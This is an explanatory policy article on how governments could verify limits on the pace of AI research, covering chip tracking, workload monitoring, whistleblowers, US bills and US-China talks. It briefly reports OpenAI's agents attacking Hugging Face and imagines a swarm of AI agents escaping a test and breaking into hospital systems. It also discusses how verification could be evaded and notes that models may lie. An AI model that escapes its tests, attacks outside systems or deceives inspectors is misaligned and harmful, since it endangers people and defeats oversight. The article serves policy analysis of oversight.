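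The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster the company could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

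**Chips that report or restrict their own work.** A chip could keep a signed log of everything it ran, or stop working without a current licence. In principle, such chips would provide the most precise check. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which can prove what code a chip is running while keeping the data private. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government that possesses them and can spend heavily on breaking them.

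China would have to trust chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Neither could easily confirm that the other's chips contained nothing hidden, because thoroughly inspecting a finished advanced chip destroys it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that many international proposals depend on chip-based metering and enforcement that are not yet good enough for governments to use.

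One proposal is to put a separate secure processor next to each existing chip. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip can communicate with. If the processor can also block work, whoever controls it could shut down another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

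### Telling AI research from other work

Most of these tools suit a cap on training better than a waiting period or a cap on research compute, because the last two depend on what the work is for.

Inspectors could try to classify workloads from outside by measuring power use, which rises and falls in a pattern during training as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging updates. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this idea by measuring the current flowing into an H200, which is still a long way from monitoring a data centre run by an uncooperative government. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the detection rules labelled several kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of recordings. A match therefore shows only that chips are working in a training-like pattern, and an inspector would need other evidence that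 they were training a model.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not enforce a waiting period, because an agent that repairs a hospital's software and one that repairs an AI company's training code both involve running a finished model, and their power use may look the same.

Inspectors would learn more by re-running a sample of the work. The chips' owner would declare everything the chips did and save enough information for someone else to repeat it. Inspectors would choose pieces at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the answers. They would also check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' available time.

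Accounts of a data centre's work have to be very complete to rule out a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 29,000. If inspectors can confirm 91% of the month's work, the remaining 9% is too little for a banned run. But a company could spread the run over a year, and inspectors would then have to confirm more than 99% of the year's work to rule it out. Checking work by repeating it is also difficult, because a finished model may give slightly different answers to the same question. The repeats need a secure location too, since the inspectors' computers would hold the company's model and data.

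Similar methods could help check a waiting period. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove that a company's internal research uses a particular model that has passed certain tests. With the dated fingerprints that annawang proposes, inspectors could also check that the model used for research was old enough. They would still have to decide which jobs counted as AI research by looking at what people asked the model to do.

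AI could do some of the checking. Scher writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that companies already screen requests for prohibited uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every request would be much harder. Fist and Khan's report for the Institute for Progress describes an AI inspector that would examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both countries would have to trust that inspector, but developers currently can't reliably stop their own models from lying.

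Governments could instead allow chips to run only approved models. Officials would then not have to read people's requests, but they would need to know that an approved model couldn't do useful AI research, and existing tests cannot establish this. A model that can write ordinary software could probably help with at least some AI research.

### Research that needs few chips

Developing a useful idea may take very little computing power. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. At the rate used above, eight chips could do that much work in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

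Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. Some of the most important discoveries also bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. A secret group might therefore need a monitored data centre to test a promising idea properly or train a powerful model with it. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on declared chips and look for unfamiliar methods. This could keep the group from using its idea on the largest clusters, though it would not stop the group from finding the idea.

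Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. Companies could register research plans in advance, let software review their code, or have at least five employees from different divisions state that no banned work was going on. Inspectors could also test declared models for unexplained gains in ability. None of these would reveal a project whose existence governments did not suspect.

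To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments could offer informants anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people work on a banned project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. So whistleblowing becomes less reliable as companies automate more of their research, which is when governments would most want to limit such research.

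Criminal penalties might discourage people from joining secret projects. Scher speculates that such penalties could cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That estimate depends on people doing much of the work. Once AI systems can do all of it, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model.

Some of these checks could do harm. A government could use employee monitoring and interviews to suppress legitimate research or harass political opponents. Scher also discusses lie detectors but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening, so a false result could put an innocent researcher under suspicion. Whistleblower programmes are less risky because they don't require general surveillance.

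### How soon the checks could be ready

The simplest tools are available now, while the ones that would protect companies' secrets best mostly need years of work:

| Check | State in late 2026 | Time to readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable wherever a country grants access | Immediate | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable, but nobody knows how well they would work | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
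| Network taps and similar devices | Small pilots | Perhaps several months of focused work to build and install | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor beside each chip | In development | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it | Scher and Thiergart |
| New features inside chips | Not secure enough against governments | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Whole system for checking data-centre rules | Does not exist | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

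These estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and assume a serious programme, which nobody had started by August 2026. By one optimistic count in Fist and Khan's report, barely 50 people worldwide were then working on technical verification. Engineers might build and install the network devices in the estimated several months, but governments could not depend on them until the neutral data centre and reliable analysis were also in place.

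Equipment is also a bottleneck, because a leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes tens of millions. Fist and Khan want the US government and AI companies to form a consortium that would share test equipment, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. In one competition, teams would make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching other teams' violations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, already runs a smaller trial in which a government-funded team tries to defeat checks on racks of H100s and publishes the results, including failures.

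AI Frontiers argues that governments could use human inspectors to check a slowdown now, without waiting for better technology. Fist and Khan agree that an early agreement is possible, but expect it to require large-scale inspections, heavy use of intelligence agencies or the closure of data centres. They warn that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". The disagreement is largely about whether governments would accept such intrusive checks. If they wouldn't, the first limits they could verify with much confidence would probably be on very large training runs, which need many chips in places that are hard to hide. Limits on what each company may do with a finished model would first require better tools or more trust.

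## Whether governments would agree

A limit on AI research can be verified only if governments admit inspectors and count chips, and no government has yet adopted a limit that would need verifying. By early December 2026, the United States had a voluntary accord with six companies, three serious proposals for a law, and a new channel with China for discussing AI accidents. Of these, only the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would let the government control how fast AI capabilities grow.

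### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

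The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| By the end of | What each company should have in place |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A safety team of its own, an auditor from outside, and a public timetable for building technical controls |
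| January 2027 | Basic company rules for those controls and, if possible, a first compliance review by independent board members |

The auditors have no deadline, so a company that hires one in December and receives a report two years later has kept its promise. None of the commitments concerns the speed of research, but they might make a later limit on it easier to enforce, because an auditor who already knew a company's records could check when its staff began using a new model.

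Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Companies would then have to hire auditors, but they would still set the pace of their own research.

The administration has been stricter in practice than its written policy suggests. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That same month, the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos until it was satisfied with the safeguards. So officials are willing to stop a model they consider dangerous, even without a general rule for when to do so.

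### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has produced many AI bills but passed few. Committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some members proposed a House bill in July that would have let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September combined a similar power with a legal duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

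*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that had appeared by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What brings the government in | Who would test models | Power over models |
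|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluation of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A planned release | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a company needs for release |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Planned use inside or outside the company | Government evaluators working in the company | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities |

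The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, but only for releases, so it would do little to slow automated research. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. Its regulator could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

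The draft lets the regulator limit the pace of AI research but doesn't specify what that pace should be. A regulator might impose a cap on research compute like Larsen and Dean's, or set a limit too high to affect any company.

Timing is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it and the president signed it on 3 January 2027, the first day of Congress's next term, the delayed measures would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If AI is improving twice as fast as it used to, companies would make as much progress during those 18 months as they once made in three years.

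Passage on the first day is also very unlikely. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline only on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto a bill, so supporters would need either his agreement or the votes of many Republicans to reach the two-thirds majority in both chambers required to override him.

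The FRONTIER Act's history suggests that agreement will be hard to reach. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version, introduced in July, had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. Trahan's revision lets states set stricter rules, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking.

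Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

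Six weeks later Amodei went much further, proposing an agency that could block training, government-approved testers, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. He may have changed his mind, or the October draft may have contained only what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. Legislators now have reason to ask which version the company will lobby for.

California could act before Congress does. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so such a law would cover much of frontier AI development, though companies might move their research elsewhere. Congress could also block the law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal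 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on model development for three years.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A law in California or Washington would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The United States and China matter far more than other countries to an international agreement. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel, which reported in July that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An agreement between them would cover about 90% of that computing power.

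By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

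Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computer systems of Chinese hospitals, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call from Washington could help establish that it was an accident. But neither country would have to slow its research to use the channel.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the result differently:

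- Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.
- China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

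The United States and China have put a shared position in writing before. After Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in their written accounts that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent may have described a real understanding that officials had not yet written down, but nobody can hold China to an understanding it has not published.

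"Human control" is also vague. A company could let AI do 99% of its research, have one employee approve each training run, and say that people were in control. Still, human control may be a better starting point for negotiations than a speed limit. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want "meaningful human oversight", and China's leaders already say they want something similar. Negotiators could try to define which research decisions people must make. A strict enough definition would slow research because people work more slowly than AI, but inspectors would have to check who had really made those decisions.

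### What China wants

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to test and assess its risks. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which was plainly aimed at American restrictions on chips. Chinese officials also raised the restrictions in talks on AI with the American government in Geneva in May 2024.

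Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. China published an accompanying action plan that covers computing power and open technology as well as security. These proposals treat safety and access to AI as parts of one bargain, and none includes a limit on the speed of frontier research.

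At a summit in New Delhi in February, the US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A bilateral deal would not contradict that policy, but it would give China less of the international role it seeks.

### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Amodei wants to keep the controls during negotiations because they slow Chinese developers, so American companies can slow down somewhat without losing their lead. The government can also offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions.

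China has reason to be suspicious when the United States asks it to slow down while also denying it chips. American officials might want safety, a permanent lead or both, and Chinese officials can't easily tell which. But if the United States relaxes its chip export controls first, it gives up its main inducement and may strengthen the country it is trying to restrain.

The design of the limit could ease this problem. Suppose American companies have 75 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 15, in line with the UN panel's figures, and an agreement lets each country use 10% for capabilities research. American researchers get 7.5 units and Chinese researchers get 1.5, so the United States keeps its five-to-one advantage. If the agreement instead allows each country 1.5 units, the United States loses that advantage in capabilities research.

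| Type of limit | American research compute | Chinese research compute | Effect of selling China more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each country's total | 7.5 units | 1.5 units | Raises China's research limit |
| The same fixed amount for each | 1.5 units | 1.5 units | Leaves the research limit unchanged |

China would prefer the fixed amount. The United States would give up more research under it, but could sell chips to China more safely, because Chinese companies would have to use the extra chips to serve customers or do safety work. The sales would be safer only while the agreement lasted, because if it collapsed, China would start the next race with more chips than it has now.

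Chinese companies with smuggled chips would have to reveal them to make a truthful declaration, and doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. Negotiators might need to offer an amnesty.

Offering China more chips in return for slower research would be unpopular in Congress. In early December, members of both parties harshly questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. A president who made such an offer would have to persuade many of the same members.

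### What arms control suggests

Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the treaties that capped missiles during the Cold War. Earlier governments reached agreements with rivals they deeply distrusted, but mostly over things that were easy to count or detect.

| Agreement | What it limited | How countries checked | Length of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Their own observers and intelligence | Three months |
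| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Their own detectors | Nearly five years |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Two and a half years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | Six years, with a long break |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites, exchanged data and inspectors | Nine years |

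The 1963 nuclear test ban is the most encouraging precedent for a partial agreement. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They left out underground tests and banned the rest, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders. An AI agreement could likewise begin with very large training runs and leave small experiments for later. But both countries continued testing underground for decades, and AI companies would continue whatever research the agreement left out.

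SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile. The US arsenal of long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Compute multipliers could weaken a training cap in the same way, since developers would get more capability from each permitted run.

Japan's experience under the Washington Naval Treaty bears on whether China would accept a permanent second place in AI. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. In return, those two agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. A country that is behind may accept a lower limit in exchange for something valuable, but may leave once it thinks it can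 do better.

Missiles were also simpler to limit by treaty, because governments owned them, earned nothing from them and could retire some by order. Private companies own most frontier models and sell access to them, so an American president would need either a law or at least the companies' cooperation to restrain them. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate never voted on SALT II, which was signed in 1979.

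AI probably differs most from missiles in how fast it changes. Missile numbers changed slowly enough for negotiators to spend years on definitions. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and took as long as SALT I, they would finish in the middle of 2029. The models they covered would have changed several times by then, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for adjusting limits than on one fixed number.

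### Whether voters or a crisis could change the politics

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of Americans held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. A poll mentioned by Hashim and colleagues found that voters also want the next president to back a slowdown.

These answers should make a limit less risky for politicians to support, but they are weaker evidence that voters would accept its drawbacks. People who say AI is developing too fast may still object to a rule that delays a medicine, lowers the value of a pension or lets China catch up. Many may also be thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than automated research.

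Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has argued that a crisis could open the way to an international agreement. The obvious precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They agreed on an emergency hotline the following June and signed a partial nuclear test ban in August, after final negotiations that took less than two weeks.

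Those negotiators built on work that began in 1958, when scientists from both sides met to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Governments had argued about inspections ever since. The crisis made leaders willing to sign an agreement that was nearly ready. This history supports the July signatories' request to develop the tools for pacing now, even if no government is ready to use them.

The Hugging Face attack was a much smaller shock, and its political effects were mixed. It helped to produce bills, and Trump, who called fears about AI a hoax in September, signed the accord and announced the task force within three weeks. But he still opposed "robust regulation" in November, and no company was legally required to slow down. A larger disaster might produce stricter rules, but it might also lead each government to blame the other and race harder, particularly if nobody could quickly establish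 whose AI was responsible.

### What other governments could do

Most other governments have joined declarations that commit them to very little. In New Delhi in February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published on 2 September, emphasised productivity and industrial growth.

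All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. When organisers asked for views on priorities beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Many countries might therefore want access to AI in exchange for supporting a limit, much as China does. The dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

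A few countries have more leverage because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could refuse to license exports of ASML's machines to a country that rejected an agreement, and Taiwan and South Korea could restrict processors and memory. Together they could pressure the United States as well as China, since American companies depend on the same suppliers. Restricting supplies to the United States would be a drastic step against an ally that helps protect some of them. The Netherlands has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles.

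The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but these duties mostly depend on the company making a model available in Europe. The EU could also use its large market as leverage, by requiring evidence of how a company uses its unreleased models before allowing it to sell its next model there. For now the EU is easing some of its rules, and this summer it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months.

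Smaller countries could also make a US-China agreement easier to operate. They could supply inspectors whom both sides accept, or host the neutral data centre where computers would check each country's declared work. Switzerland and Singapore might be plausible hosts because both have long experience dealing with Washington and Beijing. A host would need to protect some of the world's most valuable secrets, so it would have to start building the site well before the two governments were ready to sign.
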